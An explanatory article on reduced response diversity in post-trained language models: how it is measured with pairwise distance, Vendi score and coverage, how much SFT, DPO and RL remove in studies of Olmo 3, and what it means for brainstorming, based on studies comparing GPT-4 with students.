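# Practical consequences of reduced response diversity in language models

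## What does it mean for a model's answers to lack variety, and how is it measured?

Response diversity is how much a language model's answers differ from one another when someone runs the same prompt many times. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to have less of it than the raw text-predicting models developers build them from. An assistant asked for a joke in ten separate conversations may well give the same one several times. Repetition is fine when a question has one right answer, such as the capital of Peru, but it is a problem for someone who wants fifty product ideas, ten thousand varied training examples, a simulated panel of voters, or a set of safety tests that covers unusual cases.

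A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer ends. Multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens and the result is the probability of the whole answer. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over complete answers, and the answer on the screen is a single draw from it. (Temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, changes the distribution before the draw.)

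Suppose a model, asked to name a new café, answers "The Daily Grind" 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% equally among ten other names. A single answer can't show this pattern, so researchers need to use independent sampling, which means running the prompt in many separate sessions that share no text, and then compare the answers.

### From base model to assistant

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* describes the two steps developers usually follow to train a language model. They pre-train it on a large and varied body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more curated set. Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Because its training text comes from many authors, its continuations vary widely, and many are useless as answers.

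Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning follows, using judgements of which answer is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

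The reward model does not give higher scores for variety. If two café names are equally good, a model that always gives the first scores as well as a model that alternates. The only term in RLHF that counteracts this loss of variety is a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model, and it may not be enough. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, common settings, such as a weak penalty or several answers with equal rewards, tend to make the training target itself concentrate on a single high-reward region.

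Mode collapse is the concentration of most of a model's probability on a few typical answers. The term predates chat assistants. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) treat it as a known shortcoming of generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator that might learn from pictures of many objects and then produce only some of them. *Generative AI mode collapse* extends the term to language models after post-training and lists the "ChatGPTese" style among the symptoms. Although the term suggests a breakdown, developers want a model to put nearly all its probability on the right answer when a question has only one.

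Model collapse is different from mode collapse, despite the similar name. It happens over several generations of models, when each learns from text that an earlier one wrote and rare content gradually drops out. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), citing Shumailov and colleagues, describes this as the progressive disappearance of the distribution's tails. Mode collapse can happen in one model during a single course of post-training, and anyone can look for it by giving the model the same prompt repeatedly.

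### One prompt or many, wording or meaning

A model's answers can lack variety within a prompt but still vary across prompts. For example, a model could give the same café name whenever it is asked for one, and do the same with limericks and dinner recipes, yet its answers to 500 different prompts would look varied when taken together. Kirk and colleagues therefore measured both kinds of variety. For variety within a prompt, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored each set of 16, and averaged the scores. For variety across prompts, they took the first answer to each of the 500 prompts and scored those together. Compared with SFT, RLHF substantially reduced variety within a prompt, but it reduced variety across prompts less, and only on some of their measures.

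Variety among answers to the same prompt and variety across prompts can even move in opposite directions. *ORPO* (2024), which introduced the preference-tuning method of that name, compared it with DPO on two small models, drawing eight answers per prompt. For both models, the ORPO version gave more uniform answers to a single prompt than the DPO version did. For one of them, Phi-2, the ORPO version's answers also varied more across prompts, which the paper interprets as a sign that they fitted their instructions more closely. A high diversity score for outputs pooled from many prompts therefore doesn't show how varied the answers will be when a user asks one question a hundred times. Response diversity here always means variety within a prompt.

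A model's answers can vary in wording (lexical diversity) and in meaning (semantic diversity). Two stories can share almost no phrases and still have the same plot, such as a lonely lighthouse keeper rescuing a stranger. Researchers usually measure lexical diversity by counting distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) and correcting for length, because longer texts contain more distinct n-grams. Measuring semantic diversity requires a way to compare what two texts are about, and most of the technical difficulty lies in that comparison.

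### Measuring variety of meaning

The usual tool is an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine distance is one minus this cosine.

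Average pairwise cosine distance is the mean cosine distance over every pair of answers in a set, so 16 answers give 120 distances to average. A result near 0 means that the answers are all very similar, and a result near 1 means that they have little in common. The measure is popular and takes little compute, but it has a defect that shows up in simple cases.

Friedman and Dieng proposed an alternative based on ecology. Ecologists often express the diversity of a habitat as the exponential of the entropy of its species, entropy being a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. A forest with n equally common species scores n, and the score falls towards 1 as a single species takes over. Model answers carry no species labels, so Friedman and Dieng replaced the species with a table of similarities. For n answers, write the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table K, with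 1s along the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. Then find the eigenvalues λ of the result, which are numbers that express how many independent directions the table contains and how much weight each one has. The Vendi score is

exp( − Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ).

Take four answers that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs. The table is

| | A | A′ | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
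| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the matrix by four leaves two separate two-by-two blocks in which every entry is 1/4. Because the entries in each block are equal, one of its eigenvalues is the sum of a row, 1/2, and the other is 0, so the four eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Each 1/2 contributes ½ log 2 to the entropy and the zeros contribute nothing, so the entropy is log 2 and its exponential is 2. The set therefore effectively contains two different answers, which agrees with a count by eye.

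The average pairwise distance of the same four answers is 0.67, since four of the six pairs have distance 1 and two have distance 0. That number is harder to read, and it gets less informative as variety grows. Here is what both measures give for sixteen answers that fall into equal groups, identical within a group and wholly unlike between groups:

| Number of groups | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
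|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

Going from eight kinds of answer to sixteen raises the average distance only from 0.93 to 1.00, so a reader comparing the two scores could easily miss that the number of ideas had doubled.

Real answers never separate this cleanly. Sixteen stories written for one prompt share a subject, so their similarities stay well above 0 and their Vendi score stays well below 16. A score is most informative when compared with another score for the same prompts, the same number of answers and the same embedding model.

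Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of such measures so far in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into variety (how many categories a collection contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They then built series of five collections that differed in only one of these properties, and checked whether each of 21 measures ranked the five correctly. No measure responded to only one property. Average pairwise distance did about half as well on sentences from Wikipedia as it had on artificial data, and they advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and summarises its structure, performed best overall, and they recommend the standard Vendi score as the next choice.

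Their result only partly applies to chat answers. Each collection held 10,000 single sentences rather than sixteen answers to one question, and some results changed when they swapped the embedding model. As expected, an embedding model built to detect style could not measure variety of meaning. But the average distance shows the same weakness in the sixteen-answer table, which uses no embedding model.

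### Counting different answers, and checking them against a list

A more direct approach sorts the answers into groups and counts the groups. The benchmark *NoveltyBench* (2025) puts two answers in the same group if the second would give a user nothing of distinct value. People labelled pairs of answers by that rule, and a small classifier trained on 1,000 of those pairs now does the sorting. In the standard procedure, as *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes it, a model answers each prompt ten times and the novelty score is the number of groups among the ten answers. A companion score adds up the quality of the answers and gives no credit for repeats. The count is easy to explain, but it depends on where the classifier draws the line between "the same" and "different", which isn't obvious for two poems about autumn, for example.

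Average distance, the Vendi score and the group count can be computed from the answers alone. Coverage is the share of a target space of ideas, cases or risks that the answers reach, so it also requires a definition of that space. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into two scores that compare a candidate collection with a reference collection. Fidelity is high when every candidate lies near something in the reference. Diversity, as the paper defines it, is high when the candidates also spread over the whole reference in the right proportions.

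If a reference has four equally common topics, all equally far apart, and all the candidates concern the same one, then every candidate sits exactly on a reference topic and fidelity is 1. To match the reference, three quarters of the candidates would have to move to other topics, so the average cost per candidate is three quarters of the distance between two topics. The method divides this cost by the average distance between two random reference items, which is the same here, and takes the exponential of minus the result. The diversity score is therefore 0.37. Candidates spread evenly over two of the four topics score 0.51, and candidates spread evenly over all four score 1.

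Coverage is often what users care about, especially in safety testing, where ten very different tests can all miss the same fault. But to measure coverage, someone must supply a reference to compare the answers against. No complete list of café names exists, and a list of known risks leaves out the unknown ones.

### How many different answers will twenty draws give?

If the probability of each answer is known, the expected number of different answers follows from a short calculation. Let answer i have probability pᵢ. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − pᵢ. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and it turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these chances over all the possible answers gives the expected number of different ones:

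E = Σ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ].

In the café example, the expected number of different names in twenty draws is the sum of each name's probability of appearing at least once. "The Daily Grind" is practically certain to appear, so it adds 1. Each of the ten rare names adds 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, so together they add 1.8. Twenty draws therefore yield about 2.8 different names on average. A model that gave all eleven names equal probability would yield 11 × (1 − (10/11)²⁰), or about 9.4.

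Both models can produce the same eleven names. In Su and colleagues' terms, they have equal variety but very unequal balance. Because the lopsided model rarely produces some of the names, it would need about 180 draws to match what the even one produces in twenty. How much this matters depends on the cost of each draw and on whether a person or program can sort through the repeats.

The example also shows how a tally of different answers differs from the Vendi score. A tally counts a rare name in full once it appears, while the Vendi score weights it roughly by how common it is. Calculated directly from the café probabilities, treating the names as completely dissimilar, the Vendi score is 11 for the even model and 1.7 for the lopsided one. A tally suits brainstorming, where each idea is needed only once. The Vendi score is closer to what someone simulating a population needs, because the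 proportions matter there.

Researchers can't list the probability of every possible free-text answer, so they sample answers and count how many are different. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses diff@k, the average number of different answers to a reasoning question in k draws. Any such figure has to be reported with the number of draws, because an average of 2.8 different answers is low variety for twenty draws but high variety for three. The length correction for distinct n-grams in Karouzos and colleagues applies the same formula for the expected number of different items to wording, treating every item in the vocabulary as equally likely.

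### How the measures mislead

A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured both on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, before and after post-training of the open model Olmo 3. For the version trained to reason before it answers, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting n-grams alone would have shown a large gain in diversity.

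Tuning does not always change the variety of a model's wording in the same direction. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models had more varied vocabulary than their base models but less variety in sentence structure and meaning. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites work in which preference tuning reduced variety of both wording and meaning among answers to the same prompt. The kind of text seems to explain some of the disagreement. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that preference tuning made the wording of programs more uniform and the wording of stories more varied. A measure of lexical variety is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of semantic variety.

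Bad answers can also make a model seem more diverse than it is. Strings of random tokens, for example, differ greatly from one another but are worthless. To address this problem, Shypula and colleagues measured diversity among valid answers only. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all the tests. The score was the number of different valid programs divided by 32. A base model looked the most diverse when measured by cosine distance, although very few of its programs worked. When only valid programs counted, preference-tuned models scored higher than both base and SFT models.

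This is consistent with the claim that preference tuning narrows a model. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models did. They still produced more distinct valid programs overall because so many more of their programs ran. Suppose one model writes 8 working programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 28, half of them duplicates. The second model is more repetitive, but it produces 14 different working programs to the first's 8, so it is the better choice for 32 samples. With thousands of samples and an easy way to discard failures, the second model might not be the better choice. Shypula and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others. Their validity test was also lenient, since a program could pass without doing anything useful.

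A diversity formula needs to be written carefully to keep errors from counting as variety. The same paper defines a second score that compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. As written, the formula gives 32 identical working programs a score of 0, but the score rises to 0.52 if half of them break.

Karouzos and colleagues compute diversity twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones, and treat the difference as variety that comes from mistakes. In one experiment, they stopped a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. Accuracy dropped, and a measure of how much the answers contradict one another rose from 0.70 to 0.87, but the average distance in meaning between answers did not change. They concluded that the model was producing a wider range of wrong answers but not a wider range of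 correct methods.

Studies often report the average cosine distance and the Vendi score together. Karouzos and colleagues point out that in their own work both come from the same table of similarities, so agreement between the two is expected and confirms little. They also note that a set of answers can score well on every measure of spread and still leave out a whole point of view.

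## How much variety does training remove?

In the most detailed measurement, training removed about two thirds of the variety in meaning from the responses of one family of small open models. The loss differs greatly between tasks, and some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

Kirk and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of SFT and RLHF in 2023. Earlier papers had reported that RLHF made outputs more uniform, but they relied on simple counts of shared wording. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a small model, to summarise Reddit posts, and compared a version that had only been through SFT with one that had gone on to RLHF. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but they contradicted one another about as often as the SFT summaries did. OPT, a second family of models, showed the same trends across five sizes.

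On general instructions, the same team found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that this was due to their measures, which suit short texts, and to the extra length of RLHF answers. They also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model. It made answers to the same prompt even more alike and lowered their quality, although it should have preserved variety.

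The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its models are old, and it compared RLHF with SFT rather than with the base model, so it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### The loss at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues filled that gap in April 2026 by studying Olmo 3, whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers for each prompt.

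Two versions of the model matter most here. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards that a program can check. For Think, the researchers removed the reasoning and scored only the final answers. This table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's average pairwise distance in meaning, averaged over the 15 tasks:

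| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Base variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so sixteen answers from a finished assistant effectively contained fewer than two distinct answers.

Developers started Instruct from the Think checkpoint that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model, and then trained it on a broader set of examples. This second round of SFT raised its variety from 38% of the base model's to 62%, so imitating examples can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. DPO and RL then reduced its variety to 34%, slightly below where Instruct started.

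The loss of variety differed widely between tasks. Both finished versions kept 22% of the base model's variety on questions about contested values and about a fifth on one-sentence news summaries. Think's highest figure was 62%, on geometry problems, and Instruct's was 59%, on summaries of Reddit posts. Stories were the base model's most varied responses, with a Vendi score of 6.9, but the score fell to 2.6 in both finished versions.

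Six of the checkpoints were trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but also most of its faults. Their accuracy on school mathematics was between 50% and 61%, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model judge rated their stories about level with the base model's, but preferred Think's and Instruct's stories more than 97% of the time.

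Sampling settings don't explain the loss. Karouzos and colleagues ran every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, which is lower than the developers recommend for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the gap would have looked slightly larger.

Karouzos and colleagues reported that stopping the Think checkpoints from writing out their reasoning did not restore variety on any task, including school mathematics. Their results for summarising don't fit that claim. Without reasoning, the average distance between summaries of a Reddit post doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and news summaries also became more varied. The quality of the summaries dropped sharply, however, so much of the added variety may have been error. On most other tasks, suppressing the reasoning changed little, which supports their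 broader conclusion that the narrowing is in the trained model itself.

### Did training remove mistakes or good answers?

A base model asked for a summary may wander off the subject, invent facts or break off halfway. If training removed only outputs like these, answers would become more alike without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the view that the loss of variety is just quality control to Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025). The programming experiment by Shypula and colleagues gives this view some support, since much of the base model's apparent variety came from programs that didn't run.

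The separate scores that Karouzos and colleagues computed for all answers and for correct answers alone test this view on the six tasks whose answers a program can check. If training had removed only mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied after training as before. The figures for four of the tasks allow a direct comparison of the base model with Instruct:

| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers only | Share of the fall still present among correct answers |
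|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The last column shows the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers. Karouzos and colleagues give similar shares for three of these tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP they give 38%, which is hard to reconcile with the distances they report for either finished version. Program structure also seems to have narrowed substantially on MBPP, where the average difference between correct programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69 by their measure, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

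The tasks differ because the base model's variety had different sources. An IFEval instruction such as "write at least 300 words without commas" allows many good answers. The base model followed these instructions about 45% of the time, and its successful answers were almost as varied as its answers overall. Most of the variety that training removed there was among acceptable answers. On HumanEval, the base model seldom wrote a working function, so most of its variety was among broken ones. The paper gives its success rate as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another, so the actual rate is unclear. Either way, the measure of variety among its correct functions is based on few examples.

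The method may also understate the narrowing. It can only use prompts for which a model gave at least two correct answers, and for the base model those are probably the easier ones. Easy problems often have one obvious solution, so training has little variety to remove.

Based on the table's figures, quality control explains most of the loss on HumanEval, about a third of it on school mathematics, and very little on IFEval. The rest of the loss on school mathematics is small in practice, because the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7, and the finished versions scored between 1.3 and 1.6. A pupil who needs one correct solution loses nothing, although a majority vote adds less when the answers are nearly identical.

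Stories and questions about values have no answer key, so nobody can split their loss of variety in this way. The judge's strong preference for the trained models' stories suggests that some of the base model's variety was poor writing, but it doesn't show that the good stories stayed as varied. On the values questions, Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different points of view or plain inconsistency.

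### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is that the people who compare answers prefer text that reads as typical. The reward model would then learn to score a familiar answer slightly above an equally good unusual one. A slight difference can be enough, because of the mathematics of the training objective. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result for RLHF, whose objective DPO shares. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

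(old probability of y) × exp( β × reward of y ),

where β grows as the penalty for leaving the starting model gets weaker. Suppose two café names start out equally likely and one earns a reward 0.1 higher. The penalty weight that Kirk and colleagues used, 0.05, corresponds to a β of 20. The favoured name then becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, which is a split of 88% to 12%. A reward gap of 0.3 would make it about 400 times as likely. Real training only approximates this optimum, but Dierking and colleagues found the expected pattern when they trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements: a weaker penalty made the favoured side more dominant.

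The formula also implies that answers with equal rewards keep exactly the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, so a café name that began far more likely than equally rewarded alternatives remains so.

A third proposed cause is that the example answers come from too few sources. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's later examples came from a wider set of sources, and its variety partly recovered. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on examples from only one or two models when variety matters. But they haven't tested the number of source models separately, and Instruct's examples differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning. Both versions ended with nearly the same low variety, so broader examples may only delay the loss if the later training stages stay the same.

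### Favourite answers in the base model

All three explanations place the cause in post-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that much of the narrowing is already latent in the base model, and that SFT reveals and strengthens it. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 model families. The answers were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RL made them only modestly more so. Largely the same questions produced the most uniform answers after SFT and after the later stages.

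They then asked three base models, which had not been through post-training, to complete metaphors such as "Time is a ...". With a plain introduction, the completions varied widely, comparing time to a worm or a rubber band, for example. When the researchers put a cheerful assistant's opening, "Sure! Happy to help", before the same text, the variety largely disappeared. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. There were also clear favourites for the other four subjects, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, but most were much less dominant.

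Fortier and colleagues tested whether SFT could create a new favourite. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, and favourites appeared for four of the five subjects even though the examples contained none of them. Adding one example of a subject's existing favourite raised its share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example of an odd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect, but the model learned the odd comparison for time after five to seven copies.

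That last result weakens their claim that SFT cannot introduce a favourite, since ordinary training sets may repeat a pattern far more than seven times. The experiment also covered only five subjects and fine-tuned only one small model. Further training sometimes replaced the base model's favourite with a different one. A base model's reaction to "Sure! Happy to help" may partly come from assistant-written text in its original training data. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to settle on its favourites.

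These findings are compatible with the large losses in Olmo 3. A base model given a bare prompt can continue in the style of many kinds of author, so its answers vary. Post-training makes it answer as an assistant every time, and in that role the base model may already give a few answers much more often than others. If so, both the original training text and post-training contribute to the uniformity, and using a base model won't restore much variety when the prompt suggests an assistant.

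### Are newer models more varied?

There is some evidence that language models' answers lack variety, at least in the facts and opinions they give. Dustin Wright and colleagues tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 wordings of the question taken from real users' chats. The answers contained around 70 million separate claims, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The researchers compared the variety of these claims with that of the results from a basic web search.

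*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), the current version of the paper, reports that newer models tended to give more varied claims than older ones, and presents this as evidence against work that had found no improvement. Every model was still less varied than web search. The most varied was OpenAI's GPT-5, which has since had successors, and it was at least 18.7% less varied than Google, according to the University of Copenhagen. An earlier version of the paper, *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, reported that larger models were less varied than smaller ones. If that holds more widely, results from 7-billion-parameter models such as Olmo 3 could understate the problem in the largest assistants. Letting a model look up documents before answering increased variety, though the size of the increase depended on which country the topic concerned.

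This trend doesn't show that a newer model will give more varied answers to one repeated prompt. Wright and colleagues collected claims across 200 wordings of each question, so a model could score well by answering each wording differently, even if it gave the same answer every time a wording was repeated.

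## Does it make brainstorming worse?

A company that collects 200 product ideas usually develops one or two and discards the rest, so the quality of the best idea matters more than the average. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each new idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality, as earlier research on innovation did. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality and the spread in their quality.

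If quality follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the best of n independent ideas is

μ + σcₙ,

where cₙ is the expected best of n draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.5 for ten draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Here is the expected best idea from three imaginary sources, scored out of 100:

| Source | Average | Standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
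|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| Model with the same spread | 46 | 7 | 56.8 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Model with half the spread | 46 | 3.5 | 51.4 | 54.8 | 57.3 |

The model with the same spread as people needs about 13 ideas to match the best of 100 human ideas. With ten ideas each, the best idea from the model with half the spread is slightly better than the best from people, but with 1,000 each it is much worse. A higher average improves the best idea by the same amount however many ideas there are, while a wider spread improves it more as the number grows.

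The spread in this formula is the spread of quality, which can be wide even when the ideas are similar in meaning. Two hundred designs for a desk lamp can range from useless to excellent. Variety of meaning affects the best idea less directly. A repeated idea gives no new chance of success, so n should count only the different ones. Similar ideas also tend to fail together. If each kind of product has a 30% chance of finding any buyers, ten ideas of the same kind have a 70% chance of all failing, but ten ideas, each of a different, unrelated kind, have only a 3% chance.

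### GPT-4 against a class of students

Terwiesch and colleagues compared the quality and variety of product ideas from GPT-4 and from people. The human ideas came from 50 MBA students in a 2021 product design course, before chat assistants were widely used. The students were asked to propose a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers picked 200 of the students' ideas at random and generated 200 more with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 received the same prompt as the students for half of its ideas. For the other half, the prompt also included six ideas that had scored well in earlier classes.

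College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a percentage. Each idea received about 20 ratings. A separate panel rated how novel the ideas were compared with products they had seen.

| Source | Ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 | Average novelty | Average pairwise similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
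| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% | 0.221 |
| GPT-4, students' prompt | 100 | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% | 0.414 |
| GPT-4, prompt with examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% | 0.428 |

GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 ideas in the top tenth, so its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank that high. Because the spread of quality was similar for all three sources, GPT-4's small lead on average produced a large lead among the best ideas. If quality followed a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation of 7 points for each source, the differences in average alone would give a top 40 of about 5 student ideas, 12 ideas from the plain prompt and 23 from the prompt with examples.

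GPT-4's lead over the students does not seem to come only from writing better sales pitches. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and asked new raters to score both versions. The rewriting made no significant difference, and the results rule out a gain of more than about 2.3 points, well below GPT-4's lead. The researchers caution that MBA students have practice in pitching, so GPT-4's writing might still give it an advantage over other people.

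Other comparisons are less favourable to models working alone. Biskjaer and de Rooij's *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation* combines 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025 and finds a small but not statistically significant advantage for AI. New Atlas' *AI and humans collide in world's biggest creativity experiment* describes a test in which 100,000 people and several models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, listed ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. About half of the people beat the models, and the top tenth beat them by a wide margin. The test is weak evidence of whether anyone would buy a product, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's best ideas will beat the best human ideas on every task.

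### How similar were the ideas?

GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. The last column of the table gives the average cosine similarity between ideas from the same source. By this measure, an adjustable book holder is close to a laptop riser, while a strap for carrying a water bottle is far from both.

Part of the difference could have come from GPT-4's uniform writing style, so Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model reword all 400 ideas and measured their similarity again. About 80% of the difference remained for the plain prompt and 90% for the prompt with examples, so most of it came from the products themselves.

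The difference looks smaller on a two-dimensional map of the ideas. When the researchers projected the embeddings onto a grid of 35 squares, the students' ideas fell in 20 squares and GPT-4's in 16. Reducing several hundred dimensions to two distorts distances, so these counts are only a rough guide. They suggest that the difference came more from GPT-4 crowding its ideas into some areas than from it avoiding others.

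The study also compared 50 people with one model. A single student asked for 200 ideas would probably repeat some themes too, but the researchers did not test this. The results apply more directly to a company choosing between a group of people and a chatbot than to someone who would otherwise brainstorm alone.

Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier studies to see whether the pattern held elsewhere. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) collected problems and solutions for a circular economy, in which people reuse materials instead of throwing them away. Hubert and colleagues (2024) asked for the consequences of imaginary events, and Stevenson and colleagues (2022) asked for unusual uses of everyday objects. The ranges in the table cover six ways of prompting the model.

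| Task | Model | Similarity of human ideas | Similarity of model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular economy, problems | GPT-4 | 0.254 | 0.448–0.642 |
| Circular economy, solutions | GPT-4 | 0.382 | 0.559–0.678 |
| Consequences | GPT-4 | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| Unusual uses | GPT-3 | 0.172 | 0.190 |

The model's ideas were more alike in every comparison, and two other embedding-based measures gave the same result. Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that this may be a general property of language models, but their reanalysis covers only GPT-3 and GPT-4, both from one company. The gap was smallest for GPT-3, but that study also used a different task, so the model may not be the reason. Most of the later models tested elsewhere in the paper gave more varied product ideas than the original GPT-4, though none gave ideas as varied as the students' ideas.

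### Did the model miss anything good?

A narrower set of ideas is a loss only if some of the missing ideas were worth having. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the cosine distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4 idea and compared it with purchase intent, or how much people wanted to buy the product. Purchase intent was about 3 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of distance. On average, then, the ideas that only the students had were worse than the ones GPT-4 also came close to.

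The researchers also divided all 400 ideas at the median for purchase intent and for novelty. The students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas above the median on both, so a company looking for something both new and popular would have done equally well with either. GPT-4 produced more of the appealing but familiar ideas, and the students produced more of the novel but unappealing ones.

These findings weaken the case that uniformity hurts brainstorming, but they have limits. The distance result is an average, while a best-of-n search depends on outliers. Five of the top 40 ideas came from students, so a company that had used only GPT-4 might have missed an eighth of the best ideas. People also rated their purchase intent from short descriptions, which could lead them to underrate an unfamiliar product that would have sold well after a demonstration.

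Terwiesch and colleagues say that people explore more unusual ideas, which often appeal less to buyers. Their distance analysis only partly supports this, since student ideas far from GPT-4's were not rated as significantly more novel. Some may have been weak ideas that GPT-4 was unlikely to produce.

### One company, or every company

For a company looking for one product, the results favour using the model. Its ideas are better on average and, in this test, more likely to be excellent. Similarity matters more to a company backing several products at once, because a change in taste could make them all fail. The five successful student ideas are a reason to keep asking people too, especially since the model's ideas cost almost nothing and leave more of the budget for human ones.

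Reduced diversity matters more when competitors use the same model. In the café example, where a model gives one name 90% of the time, ten owners who each ask once will get about two different names between them. A model that gave all eleven names equal probability would supply about seven. No owner can see the problem from their own answer, because "The Daily Grind" seems like a good name unless you know that other cafés are using it.

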